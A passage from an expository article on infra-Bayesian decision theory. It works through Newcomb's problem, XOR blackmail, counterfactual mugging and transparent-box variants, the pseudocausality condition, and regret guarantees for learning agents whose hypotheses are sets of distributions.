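| Policy | Omega expects one-boxing | Omega expects two-boxing | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | Mass 1, loss 0 | Mass 0, loss 0 | **0** |
| Two-box | Mass 0, loss 0 | Mass 1, loss 1 | 1 |

Murphy now takes the larger loss in each row. The agent one-boxes, as it did with Nirvana.

### Nirvana as a contradiction

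A reward for proving a predictor wrong looks contrived, and the founders first called it a trick. They later argued that the reward follows from translating one kind of hypothesis into another.

A third-person hypothesis describes whole histories, including the agent's own actions. A first-person hypothesis instead takes the agent's action or policy as an input and returns what follows from it. The simplest way to turn a third-person hypothesis into a first-person one is to update on each action in turn, as if the agent had learned that it would take that action.

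An infra-Bayesian update must assign a value to the histories it excludes. Histories excluded by an observation keep the utility they would have had, as drawing yellow did in the urn example. The founders argue that histories excluded by the agent's own decision should instead count as contradictions, because an agent that has settled on one action no longer cares what would have happened under another.

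The worst-case rule then determines the value of a contradiction. Learning more removes distributions from a set, so its minimum rises or stays the same. Contradictory information removes all of them, and the minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, or 1 if utilities can't exceed 1. The founders had already given Nirvana these two values.

The third-person hypothesis for Newcomb's problem contains two possible histories, one-boxing with $1,000,000 and two-boxing with $1,000, and assigns them no probabilities. Updating on one-boxing keeps the first history and turns the second into a contradiction. Since a contradiction has the highest possible value, the worst case for one-boxing is $1,000,000.

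This explains why Nirvana has the value it does. It is less persuasive as an argument for one-boxing, because the hypothesis leaves out the history in which the agent takes both boxes and finds the million. A causal decision theorist would say that history is possible whenever the opaque box is full.

Counting contradictions as the best outcome also has a side effect, which appears in a problem about cosmic rays. An agent chooses between a right path worth 0.5 and a left path worth 0.4. A cosmic ray may reverse its choice and damage its later reasoning, which makes either path worth 0. The agent is 99.9 per cent sure that it will go left, and thinks it would go right only if a ray struck. An agent using evidential decision theory therefore treats going right as evidence of a ray, so it goes left and confirms its belief.

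Suppose the infra-Bayesian agent represents these beliefs as a single distribution. Going left is worth 0.999 × 0.4 + 0.001 = 0.4006. Going right is worth 0.001 × 0 + 0.999 = 0.999, because nearly all the probability falls on a contradiction, which counts as 1. The agent goes right, but for a bad reason, and the same reasoning would lead it to take a disastrous action just because it was sure it wouldn't.

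Giving the agent Knightian uncertainty about its own choice fixes this. Suppose the set contains one distribution in which the agent means to go left and another in which it means to go right, each with a 0.001 chance that a ray reverses the choice. Going left is now worth 0.4006 and going right is worth 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 = 0.5005. The agent goes right because the right-hand path is better. If the agent instead believed that choosing to go right would cause the ray, the set would contain a distribution in which it goes right and a ray is certain. Going right would then be worth 0, and the agent would go left. The agent's decision therefore depends on which hypothesis it starts from, and the translation doesn't determine which one to use.

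### XOR blackmail

The infra-Bayesian agent makes the same choice as an evidential agent in Newcomb's problem but a different one in XOR blackmail. It is therefore not equivalent to an evidential agent that gives no probability to wrong forecasts.

A house has a 1 per cent chance of termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the termites are there and can predict how the owner will respond to a letter. The letter states that exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and the owner will pay the blackmailer $1,000, or there are termites and the owner will not pay. The blackmailer sends it only if it is true. (XOR, short for "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two statements holds.)

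Once the letter has arrived, paying means that there are no termites. An owner who follows evidential decision theory therefore compares a loss of $1,000 from paying with a loss of $1,000,000 from refusing, and pays. An owner who follows causal decision theory refuses, because paying doesn't remove any termites.

Owners who would pay receive the letter whenever they have no termites, which is 99 per cent of the time. Their expected loss is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $10,990. Owners who would refuse receive it only if they have termites, and their expected loss is $10,000. Both groups have termites equally often, so the payers' extra average loss of $990 gains them nothing.

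If owners could choose a policy before any letter arrived, evidential decision theory would favour refusing, because the expected loss is $10,000 for refusing and $10,990 for paying. It favours paying only after they condition on the letter. A theory stated for single choices must therefore be applied carefully when an agent acts and observes in turn. Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to that setting and found two natural versions of the evidential theory, but only one of the causal theory.

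In the infra-Bayesian calculation, the loss is 0 for no damage, 0.001 for paying $1,000 and 1 for termites. Murphy chooses which policy the blackmailer expects.

| Owner's policy | Blackmailer expects | What happens | Mass lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Payment | 0.99: letter, owner pays; 0.01: no letter, termites | 0 | **0.01099** |
| Pay | Refusal | 0.99: no letter, no damage; 0.01: letter, owner pays (contradiction) | 0.01 | 0 |
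| Refuse | Payment | 0.99: letter, owner refuses (contradiction); 0.01: no letter, termites | 0.99 | **0.01** |
| Refuse | Refusal | 0.99: no letter, no damage; 0.01: letter, owner refuses, termites | 0 | **0.01** |

If the agent pays, Murphy does best by making the blackmailer's forecast correct, which gives an expected loss of 0.01099. If the agent refuses, the expected loss is 0.01 under either forecast. When the blackmailer wrongly expects payment, most of the probability mass disappears, but the remaining 1 per cent is the branch with the termites, so the loss is unchanged. Refusing therefore has the lower expected loss.

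The agent also refuses after opening the letter, if it updates as it did in the urn example. The environment written for a payer gives the letter a mass of 0.99, and its excluded branch adds no utility because the termites destroy the house there. Paying is worth 0.99 × 0.999 = 0.98901 in this environment, and refusing, which is a contradiction, is worth 0.99. The environment written for a refuser gives the letter a mass of 0.01, and its excluded branch adds 0.99. Refusing is worth 0.99 there, and paying is worth 1. The minimum is therefore 0.98901 for paying and 0.99 for refusing. If the agent ignored the excluded branches, it would pay, because the minimum would be 0.01 for paying and 0 for refusing.

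This result would hold even if events continued normally after a wrong forecast instead of producing a contradiction, because the worst case would still be a loss of 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing. Plain maximin over policies, like causal decision theory, thus refuses to pay the blackmailer but takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Evidential decision theory one-boxes but pays the blackmailer. The infra-Bayesian agent one-boxes because of Nirvana, and refuses to pay because it evaluates whole policies from the start.

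### Judging acts or judging policies

Kosoy said on AXRP that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem and similar paradoxes. That depends on what counts as a solution. Infra-Bayesian theorists call a policy optimal if agents who follow it have the lowest expected loss, given that the prediction depends on the policy. One-boxing and refusing the blackmailer are both optimal in this sense.

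People often argue for this standard by taunting causal decision theorists: if they're so smart, "why ain'cha rich?" Greene cites a principle from the philosopher Christopher Meacham that if followers of one theory can generally expect to be richer than followers of another, this is some reason to prefer the first. The principle doesn't favour evidential decision theory overall, because evidential decision theorists do well in Newcomb's problem but worse than causal decision theorists in XOR blackmail. Greene also notes that both groups tend to end up poor if the opaque box in Newcomb's problem is made transparent.

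Causal decision theorists, including David Lewis and Joyce, have answered the taunt. One reply is that one-boxers owe their wealth to a decision Omega made before they chose. If a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty had taken only that box, they would have received nothing instead of $1,000. If Omega rewards people for being disposed to choose badly, it may pay to have that disposition, but this does not make the choice a good one. On this view, the infra-Bayesian calculations can be correct and still give no reason to one-box.

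Greene compares the dispute to a disagreement over how to design an experiment. An experimenter testing acts would hold Omega's forecast fixed, vary the choice, and find that taking both boxes always yields $1,000 more. Another experimenter might test decision theories by assigning them to different agents and letting Omega predict each agent. Agents with a one-boxing theory would then tend to receive $1,000,000, and the others $1,000. Both experiments measure causes and effects. Greene concludes that someone can accept causal notions of expected utility and still endorse one-boxing, because the disagreement is over whether to test acts or theories.

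An evidential decision theorist could run a third experiment, which varies the act without holding the forecast fixed. It would show only that one-boxing correlates with being richer. Greene's main reservations are that rational choice seems to be about causes, and that the method may give bad advice in medical cases. For example, if a gene caused both a harmless habit and a disease, the method might lead people to give up the habit even though doing so would not protect them.

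Greene favours testing theories and follows the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails, and both win a prize if their answers match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer one answer, so they should choose at random and win half the time. In practice a large majority say "heads", so they win more than half the time. Schelling held that the best rule the players can find is a rational one, however they justify it. The example supports judging rules by results, but it isn't evidence against causal decision theory. Someone who expects the other player to say "heads" improves their own chances by saying it too, whereas one-boxing never improves the contents of a box that Omega has already filled.

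Another objection is that rational choice depends on an agent's beliefs, while results depend on the facts, so an unlucky choice can still be rational. Greene answers by imagining a situation that matches the agent's beliefs exactly and working out how well each theory does there on average, so that bad luck and false beliefs don't count against a theory.

The two sides come closest to agreeing when someone chooses a policy before the forecast. Omega's forecast of a machine depends on how its designer built it, so a designer who follows causal decision theory has a causal reason to build a one-boxer. Infra-Bayesian theory evaluates policies from the start, as the designer does. The calculations don't settle the dispute over what a person already standing in front of the boxes should do.

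### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory tells an agent to choose as though it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. Such an agent one-boxes because its choice also fixes Omega's forecast, and it refuses to pay the blackmailer because refusing saves the money and doesn't affect whether there are termites. Infra-Bayesian theorists describe their rule as an approximation to this theory, with the advantage that it can be implemented in an agent that learns from its environment.

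The advantage is real, because functional decision theory requires working out what would follow if a fixed procedure gave a different output from its actual one, and it has no general method for this. The infra-Bayesian agent needs only a set of hypotheses and a value for contradictions. Critics answer that this leaves out the logical connection between an agent's procedure and a prediction of it, which is central to functional decision theory. Kosoy replies that the structure of a hypothesis reflects the structure of the problem, and that an agent's beliefs must take a form it can learn.

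The founders originally aimed to capture a close relative, updateless decision theory, which picks the policy that looks best before any observation. They proved that the infra-Bayesian rule can exactly reproduce its choices when the agent knows which policy-dependent problem it faces, and that with a set of such problems the rule picks the policy with the best worst case. But this result concerns laws in general, and some laws do not come from a set of ordinary environments with Nirvana. The version with missing mass is sure to find the best policy, at least over many rounds, only in problems that meet a condition called pseudocausality, which Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail both do.

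## Counterfactual mugging and transparent boxes: when the model finds the best policy

The infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the lowest expected loss in Newcomb's problem and XOR blackmail. It also does so in counterfactual mugging, where a predictor asks for money after the agent has lost its chance of a reward. But it can fail to choose the best policy in the version of Newcomb's problem where it sees into both boxes before choosing.

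### Paying after the coin has landed

Vladimir Nesov introduced counterfactual mugging on the forum LessWrong in 2009. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if Omega predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. The agent knows all this and sees the coin land heads.

Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory refuses to pay, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*. Paying cannot cause a reward, because Omega gives one only on tails. Paying is evidence that Omega would have given the reward on tails, but an agent that has seen heads gives tails a probability of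 zero. Under either theory, the agent is therefore comparing a loss of $100 with no loss.

In the infra-Bayesian calculation, the loss is 0 for receiving $10,000, 1 for paying $100, and 10,000/10,100 (about 0.990) for no change. As before, Murphy chooses which policy Omega expects, and probability mass disappears wherever the agent acts against the forecast.

| Agent's policy | Omega expects | Heads | Tails | Expected loss |
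|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Payment | Agent pays $100 | Agent receives $10,000 | **0.5** |
| Pay | Refusal | Contradiction | Agent receives nothing | 0.495 |
| Refuse | Payment | Contradiction | Agent receives $10,000 | 0 |
| Refuse | Refusal | Agent keeps its money | Agent receives nothing | **0.990** |

The worst case is 0.5 for paying and 0.990 for refusing, so the agent plans to pay.

The agent also pays after seeing heads, because its update keeps the value of the tails branch, which did not occur. Utility here is 1 minus the loss. In the environment written for a payer, the tails branch adds 0.5, so paying is worth 0.5, while refusing contradicts the environment and is worth 1. In the environment written for a refuser, the tails branch adds only 0.005, so paying is worth 0.505 and refusing 0.010. The minimum is therefore 0.5 for paying and 0.010 for refusing. If the agent ignored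 the tails branch, the minimum would be 0 for paying and 0.005 for refusing, and it would keep its $100.

*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* raises the question of where the two 0.5s in the advance calculation come from, since someone who has seen heads no longer believes them. In the infra-Bayesian model, they come from the agent's initial hypothesis and need not be exact. If the agent knows only that the probability of tails is between 0.3 and 0.7, the worst-case expected loss from paying is 0.7, still well below the 0.990 from refusing. An agent that knew nothing about the coin would refuse, because the coin might always land heads.

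### Arguments over the $100

Almost everyone agrees that an agent should commit to paying if it can do so before the toss. According to the LessWrong wiki, the dispute is only about agents that made no such commitment. Nesov pointed out that the maxim "rationalists should win" could support refusing, since someone who has already seen heads only loses by paying.

Chris Leong and the forum user Cousin_it each proposed a variant that removes this asymmetry. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other result. An agent that pays on both results always gains $9,900, while one that refuses on both gets nothing, so it is clear even after the toss which agent did better. A causal decision theorist will still object that, whatever Omega has predicted, handing over the $100 leaves the agent $100 poorer.

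Another objection is that some other predictor might reward the opposite policy. A hypothetical being called No-mega, for example, gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega and nothing to anyone who would have paid. If the agent meets No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, paying is the better policy only when 4,950(1 − p) is more than 10,000p, or when p is below about one third. So the advance argument for paying depends on which predictors the agent had reason to expect, and someone surprised by Omega may never have formed such expectations.

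Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that most people would pay if Omega made such offers regularly. According to the LessWrong wiki, causal decision theory also seems to recommend paying in that case, because paying now improves the chance of a reward next time. That reason applies when Omega learns from past behaviour. In the repeated problems that infra-Bayesian theorists study, Omega forecasts the agent's policy for each round directly, so paying in one round doesn't improve the chance of a reward in the next.

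### Seeing into the boxes

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees whether the second box, opaque in the original, is full or empty before choosing. A policy specifies an action for each case, so there are four policies. The result depends on whether Omega forecasts the agent's response to a full box or to an empty one.

In the empty-box version, Omega leaves the second box empty only if it predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing it empty. The best policy is to take only the second box if it is empty and both boxes if it is full. Omega predicts that an agent with this policy would take only the empty box, so it fills the box, and the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000.

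The infra-Bayesian model selects this policy. Let the loss be 0 for $1,001,000, 0.001 for $1,000,000 and 1 for $1,000. Suppose Murphy makes Omega wrongly predict that the agent will take both boxes when the second is empty. The agent then sees an empty second box and takes only that box. This contradicts the prediction, which removes all the mass and therefore all the loss, so the policy's worst-case loss is 0. The worst-case loss is 0.001 for always taking one box and 1 for either policy that takes both boxes when the second is empty. These are also the policies' losses in the problem itself.

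In the full-box version, Omega fills the second box only if it predicts that the agent would take that box alone on seeing it full. An agent that would do so gets $1,000,000. The loss is now 0 for $1,000,000, 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing.

| If the second box is empty | If it is full | Loss in the problem | Worst-case loss in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | **0** | 1 |
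| Take one | Take both | 1 | 1 |
| Take both | Take one | **0** | **0.999** |
| Take both | Take both | 0.999 | **0.999** |

A loss of 0 is possible in the transparent-box problem, but the lowest loss the agent can guarantee in the model is 0.999. It calculates that it should take both boxes if the second is empty, and it is indifferent if the second is full. It may happen to choose the best policy, but it has no reason to, and it expects an empty box either way.

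The model fails because Murphy can always show the agent an empty box. Suppose the agent would take both boxes if the second were empty and only the second if it were full. Murphy has Omega predict that the agent will take both in either case. Omega then leaves the second box empty, the agent takes both as predicted, and no mass disappears. The prediction about the full box is wrong, but the agent never sees a full box and so cannot contradict it.

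The theory's founders distinguish the versions by what the agent gives up. In the empty-box version, it accepts a worse result in a bad situation so that the situation won't arise, like someone who refuses the blackmailer. If Omega wrongly expects it to give in, the bad situation arises and the agent can prove the forecast wrong. In the full-box version, it accepts a slightly worse result in a good situation so that the situation will arise. If Omega wrongly expects it to refuse this sacrifice, the good situation doesn't arise and the agent can't prove the forecast wrong.

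Counterfactual mugging would fail in the same way if the coin were certain to land tails. Omega would then reward a willingness to pay that it never tested. Murphy could make Omega expect refusal without penalty, and paying and refusing would both have a worst-case loss of 0.990.

### Pseudocausality

Pseudocausality is the condition that separates the two versions. Let ν stand for a prediction problem, and let ν^π be the distribution over histories when the agent follows policy π and the predictor's forecast is based on π. Write supp(ν^π) for the set of histories that have positive probability under this distribution. Write C(π*) for the set of histories in which every action is the one that policy π* prescribes, whatever the observations. The problem is pseudocausal if it has an optimal policy π* such that, for every policy π,

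if supp(ν^π) ⊆ C(π*), then π is also optimal.

In words, every inferior policy must differ from π* in at least one situation that can arise under the inferior policy. Otherwise, Murphy could put an agent that follows π* into the world meant for the inferior policy, and the agent's actions would never contradict the forecast.

The empty-box version has one optimal policy, which takes one box if the second box is empty and both if it is full. The problem is pseudocausal because each of the other three policies produces a history that conflicts with the optimal one. Always taking one box produces "full box, take one", and the other two policies produce "empty box, take both".

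The full-box version has two optimal policies, and both fail the test. One is to take both boxes if the second box is empty and one if it is full. An agent that always takes both boxes produces only the history "empty box, take both", which fits this policy, yet the agent gets just $1,000. The other optimal policy is to always take one box. An agent that takes one box when the second is empty, but would have taken both if it were full, produces the history "empty box, take one", which fits this policy, yet the agent gets nothing.

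*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* links this condition to the model's success with a theorem about repeated problems. Suppose each round's loss counts γ times as much as the previous round's, with the weights scaled to add up to 1. Let L* be the lowest expected loss the problem allows in one round. If the problem is pseudocausal, then as γ approaches 1:

- the lowest worst-case loss in the model approaches L*;
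- any policies whose worst-case loss approaches the model's lowest also have an expected loss in the problem itself that approaches L*.

One half of the proof shows that every policy's worst-case loss in the model is at least L*. Murphy can always make every forecast correct, so the worst-case loss is at least the policy's expected loss in the problem, which is itself at least L*.

For the other half, let the agent follow π* in every round. Pseudocausality implies that whenever Murphy pushes a round's loss above L*, some mass disappears. Murphy has finitely many relevant choices in a round, so at most some fraction ρ < 1 of the mass survives each time. If Murphy does this in m rounds, the total loss is at most ρ^m, since no loss exceeds 1. It is also at most 1 − γ^m + γ^m · L*, the loss if those m rounds came first and each had a loss of 1. The first bound is close to 0 when m is large, and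 the second is close to L* when m is small and γ is close to 1. Murphy therefore cannot keep the total loss above L* in the limit as γ approaches 1.

The theorem needs many rounds because a small loss of mass may not deter Murphy in a single round. The variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for $100 on either result is pseudocausal, and an agent that always pays gets $9,900, a loss of about 0.01 on the scale used for the mugging. In a single round, however, Murphy can have Omega expect payment on heads only. Half the mass disappears, but the agent loses $100 in the other half, so the worst-case loss for always paying is 0.5. Paying on heads only has the same worst-case loss, so the agent is indifferent between the two policies. With two rounds, the worst-case loss for always paying falls to about 0.25, while that for paying on heads only stays at 0.5.

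### Repairing the failure with noise

The full-box version becomes pseudocausal if the predictor sometimes errs. Suppose Omega predicts that the agent would take both boxes on seeing the second one full, but still fills that box by mistake with probability ε. The agent then has some chance of seeing a full box whatever Omega predicts, so it can contradict this prediction by taking only the full box.

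An agent that takes both boxes can now receive $1,001,000, so let the loss be 0 for that amount, about 0.001 for $1,000,000, about 0.999 for $1,000 and 1 for nothing. Consider an agent that takes both boxes if the second is empty and one if it is full. If Murphy has Omega expect it to take both boxes every time, a fraction ε of the mass disappears in each round. The average loss over n rounds is then

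0.999 · (1 − ε)^n

If an agent always takes both boxes, the forecast is correct and no mass disappears. Its worst-case loss is 0.999 · (1 − ε) for any number of rounds. The figures below are for ε = 0.01.

| Rounds | One if full: Omega always expects both | One if full: worst case | Always both: worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.989 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.366 | 0.989 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | 0.073 | 0.989 |

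At 500 rounds, Murphy does more harm by having Omega forecast wrongly in 99 rounds and correctly in the other 401 than by always making Omega expect two-boxing, the previous worst case. About 37 per cent of the mass survives, and the average loss in the surviving history is about 0.2, which gives a worst-case loss of 0.073. As the number of rounds grows, the harm from any fixed number of wrong forecasts is spread over more rounds, and a larger number of wrong forecasts destroys nearly all the mass. The worst-case loss therefore tends to 0.001, which is the loss from receiving $1,000,000 in every round and the lowest the noisy problem allows.

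This repair takes longer when the predictor is more accurate. Bringing the worst case below 0.1 takes about 370 rounds if Omega errs one time in a hundred, and about 3.7 million if it errs one time in a million. The agent also has to know a positive lower limit on the error rate. If its hypothesis allows every positive rate up to 0.01, Murphy can choose a rate so close to 0 that the noise makes no difference, and the original failure returns.

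The founders also considered putting the noise in the agent. A random device occasionally makes the agent do the opposite of what it intended, and Omega foresees this and fills or empties the box accordingly. If Omega wrongly expects the agent to take both boxes, the agent will still sometimes see a full box, and its intention there will contradict the forecast.

### What the three theories advise

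In the table, bold marks advice that agrees with the best policy.

| Problem | Best policy | Causal | Evidential | Infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | Take both | **Take one** | **Take one** |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | **Refuse** | Pay | **Refuse** |
| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | Refuse | Refuse | **Pay** |
| Transparent, empty-box version | One if empty, both if full | Always both | Always both | **One if empty, both if full** |
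| Transparent, full-box version | One if full | Always both | Always both | Both if empty, no preference if full |
| Full-box version with noise | One if full | Always both | Always both | No preference if full in one round; **one if full** over many |

The evidential entries for the transparent versions without noise assume that the agent assigns some probability to Omega making an error. If Omega never errs, no agent in the full-box version takes both boxes on seeing a full one, so the expected utility of doing so is undefined because it is conditional on an event of probability zero. The same is true of taking the empty box alone in the empty-box version.

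### Whether this answers the one-shot puzzle

In most of these problems, the infra-Bayesian agent finds the best policy in a single round. In the full-box version, it needs both noise and repetition to do so. Taking one box and taking both are tied at 0.989 with noise but only one round, and at 0.999 with repetition but no noise, however long the agent plays. Kosoy's claim on AXRP that the theory basically solves such paradoxes therefore has at least one exception.

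A larger reward for contradictions removes the need for repetition. If Nirvana is infinitely good, noise works in a single round. The founders can also do without noise by treating the agent's chance of seeing the full box as infinitesimal, meaning smaller than any positive number but not zero. The agent then takes one box. Critics see this as evidence that the designers get the answer they want by choosing how to treat impossible events. The objection has some force here because the infinitesimal chance has no counterpart in the problem as stated, whereas the chance of exposing a false forecast in the noisy problem is a fact about the predictor.

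Kosoy is inclined to think that agents should not be expected to succeed at problems that aren't pseudocausal. To succeed, an agent would have to stick to its policy after observing something its hypothesis rules out, but a learning agent that observes this has to drop the hypothesis and rely on others. Kosoy would therefore make pseudocausality part of the test for whether a decision problem is fair. Some such test is necessary because a problem could reward agents for choosing whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and failing it would not make them irrational. One critic replied that a good learner should still be able to solve problems that aren't pseudocausal. Kosoy suspects that this is provably impossible, but offered no proof.

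Impossible observations don't clearly explain why the full-box version is different. In the empty-box version, the infra-Bayesian agent adopts the best policy, which is to leave $1,000 behind on seeing an empty box, even though an agent with that policy never sees an empty box if Omega is perfect. In the full-box version, an agent with the best policy sees a full box in every round, so it has plenty of evidence that the policy works, but the infra-Bayesian agent has no reason to adopt the policy in the first place.

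The theorem yields no recommendation for someone who faces a full box once. Greene points out that the causal argument for taking both boxes applies just as well when they are transparent. Greene also cites a principle from Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve, that someone who can tell which option they would prefer with full information should choose it now. If the choice does not affect the boxes' contents, this principle implies that a theory should recommend the same choice whether or not the agent can see inside. The infra-Bayesian agent fails this test in a single round, because it takes one box when the box is opaque but has no preference between taking one box and taking both when it can see that the box is full. A designer whose machine will meet a fallible predictor thousands of times can rely on the theorem if the machine's hypothesis includes a realistic error rate.

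## Repeated choice in an unknown environment: learning with sets as hypotheses

In the repeated prediction problems, the agent already knew which problem it faced. Most agents have to learn about their environment while acting in it, and their early mistakes reduce their reward. The simplest model of this is the bandit problem, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In each round the agent picks one of several options, called arms, and sees only that arm's reward. Infra-Bayesian theory is meant for bandits in which a stable pattern governs only part of the arms' rewards.

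### Regret in an ordinary bandit

In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the agent doesn't know. The agent's regret over N rounds is N times the best arm's expected reward, minus the agent's expected total reward. Regret grows in proportion to N if the agent never learns, but if it does learn, its regret per round tends to zero.

Kosoy starts from a standard algorithm called UCB, for "upper confidence bound". It scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks as the agent tries the arm more often, and it pulls the arm with the highest score. If that score is accurate, the agent has found a good arm, and if it is too high, pulling the arm soon lowers it. With k arms and rewards between −1 and 1, the regret of UCB is at most 8√(kN ln N) + 3k. No algorithm can do much better in general, because for every algorithm there is some bandit on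 which its regret is at least √(kN)/10.

A class of hypotheses is learnable if some way of acting makes the regret per round tend to zero as the agent's horizon grows, whichever hypothesis in the class is true. Every class of stochastic bandits is learnable. A class with traps, which are mistakes the agent can never undo, may not be learnable. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example with two environments and two possible first moves. In one environment, the first move A leads to the best possible result in every later round, and B leads to the worst. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. The agent has to make its first move before it can learn which environment it is in, so no policy has low regret in both.

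### How a good learner can fail outside its class

Learnability guarantees nothing about environments outside the class. The same post constructs an agent with a good action that always has loss 0 and a bad action that always has loss 1. The agent sees a 0 or a 1 in each round, and every hypothesis it considers is a bandit, so the chance of a 1 depends only on the latest action. It takes the bad action as long as the observations alternate strictly between 0 and 1, and after the first break in the pattern it takes the good action forever.

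This policy has very low regret in every bandit. If the observations are fair coin tosses, the agent takes the bad action twice on average, and that average is at most about 2.2 in any bandit. But in a world where the observations alternate, the agent takes the bad action in every round.

Adding a hypothesis that predicts alternation fixes this failure but leaves others. Suppose the agent considers every environment that has finitely many hidden states and in which it can get from any state to any other. A policy can have low regret in all of them and still fail whenever the 1s appear at exactly the square-free positions (numbers not divisible by any square larger than 1). All of the agent's hypotheses make that sequence extremely unlikely, so failing on it adds almost nothing to expected regret. But such a regular sequence might be common in the real world.

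Choosing the best policy under a prior, instead of any policy with low regret, may not avoid this problem. The post gives the example of an agent that loses a little utility whenever it takes a certain action, and also loses utility for each bad observation. Its actions don't affect what it observes, but the observations happen to spell out, in Morse code, a promise of many good observations if the agent keeps taking that action until a certain round. When that round passes without the promised observations, a new message contains an apology and a larger promise. Under some priors, only hypotheses in which the promise is true give such a message any significant probability, so the agent keeps believing the messages for a substantial share of its life.

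### Laws as hypotheses

An infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses are laws, which map each policy to a set of distributions over histories. In a bandit problem, a simple law assigns a credal set to each arm. In each round, nature may draw the outcome from any distribution in the chosen arm's set. Nature's choice of distribution may change from round to round and depend on everything that has happened so far.

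Suppose a shop orders from one of two suppliers each day and earns 1 if the delivery arrives on time and 0 if it doesn't. Under law L, the left supplier is on time with probability at least 0.6 every day, whatever happened before, and the right supplier may do anything. Law R is the same with the suppliers exchanged. Each law constrains only one supplier, whose probability of being on time on any given day could be anywhere from 0.6 to 1.

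Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, define regret for such hypotheses. The value of a law Λ is the best worst-case reward that any arm has under it:

v(Λ) = max_a min_{P∈Λ(a)} E_P[r]

An environment is consistent with the law if, after every history and for every arm, its distribution of outcomes lies in that arm's set. The regret of a policy π under Λ is then

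Reg(π, Λ) = N · v(Λ) − min (expected total reward of π)

where the minimum is over all environments consistent with Λ. Both suppliers' laws have a value of 0.6.

A class of laws is learnable if some way of acting makes regret per round tend to zero under every law in the class. (Appel and Kosoy require slightly more, that regret grow no faster than N^p for some p below 1.) This gives the infra-Bayesian guarantee that, if the true environment is consistent with a law in a learnable class, the agent's long-run average reward is at least that law's value. Several laws can be true at once, since a law only limits what may happen, and the agent is then guaranteed at least the highest of their values.

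The shop can learn its two laws with a simple policy. It orders from the left supplier until the share of on-time deliveries falls below 0.6 by more than chance would explain, then switches permanently to the right supplier. If law L is true, the shop will almost certainly never switch. If only law R is true, the left supplier may perform well for years and then fail, but the shop gets roughly 0.6 a day before the switch and at least 0.6 afterwards. Its total shortfall grows about as fast as √(N ln N). The shop may never find out which law is true, and it doesn't need to, because relying on a false law does no harm as long as deliveries are as good as they would be if the law were true.

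Adding one law to that agent's class, under which the observations can be anything, also rules out the failure on alternating observations. The good action never incurs a loss, so the agent can guarantee a loss of 0 under this law. The odd policy cannot guarantee this, because Murphy can choose alternating observations and make it lose 1 in every round. Any policy that learns the enlarged class must therefore take the good action in nearly every round, in every environment, including those where the old class did not constrain the policy.

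The Morse-code failure is harder to remove. Suppose the useless action adds a loss of 0.1 and an unwelcome observation adds 0.9. If the observations may be anything, the lowest loss the agent can guarantee is 0.9 a round. If half the observations turn out to be welcome, the agent loses 0.45 a round on average from the others. Taking the useless action every time would raise this to 0.55, still far below 0.9. The guarantee limits only the agent's total loss, so after good luck the agent can waste a good deal and still meet it.

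### A prior over laws

An agent with many laws needs some way to weigh them against each other. The usual infra-Bayesian answer is an ordinary prior, which gives each law Λ_i a weight w_i, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent chooses the policy π that maximises

V(π) = Σ_i w_i · min_{P∈Λ_i(π)} E_P[U]

Murphy picks the worst environment within each law but cannot change the weights. The rule reduces to Bayesian expected utility if every law contains a single environment, and to maximin if there is only one law.

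The weighted sum of worst cases is also the worst case over one mixed set. Take one distribution from each law's set, average them with the weights w_i, and collect all the averages that can arise in this way:

M(π) = { Σ_i w_i · P_i : P_i ∈ Λ_i(π) }

The expected utility under such an average is Σ_i w_i · E_{P_i}[U]. Murphy can choose each P_i separately, so the smallest possible sum is the sum of the smallest terms, which is V(π). When the credal sets don't depend on the policy, the rule is therefore Γ-maximin with credal set M. For example, if an agent gives a weight of 0.8 to the law that a coin is fair and 0.2 to the law that allows any probability of heads, M contains every probability of heads from 0.4 to 0.6. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.4, which is the lower expectation over that interval.

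Aryal and colleagues use the same averaging for infradistributions and call it a classical mixture. They contrast it with a Knightian mixture, which pools the members of all the sets without weights. For the coin, pooling would allow any probability of heads from 0 to 1, so the bet would be worth nothing.

Some readers of the theory have asked why an agent that distrusts exact probabilities should assign them to laws. One reason is that if the agent pooled the laws instead, a single law that allows a utility of 0 under every policy would make it indifferent between all policies. With weights, a law under which all policies are equally bad adds the same amount to every policy's value, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Kosoy notes that one can also leave the weights unspecified and judge a policy by its greatest regret over the laws. A law that makes all policies equally bad doesn't distort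 that comparison either, because every policy has zero regret under it.

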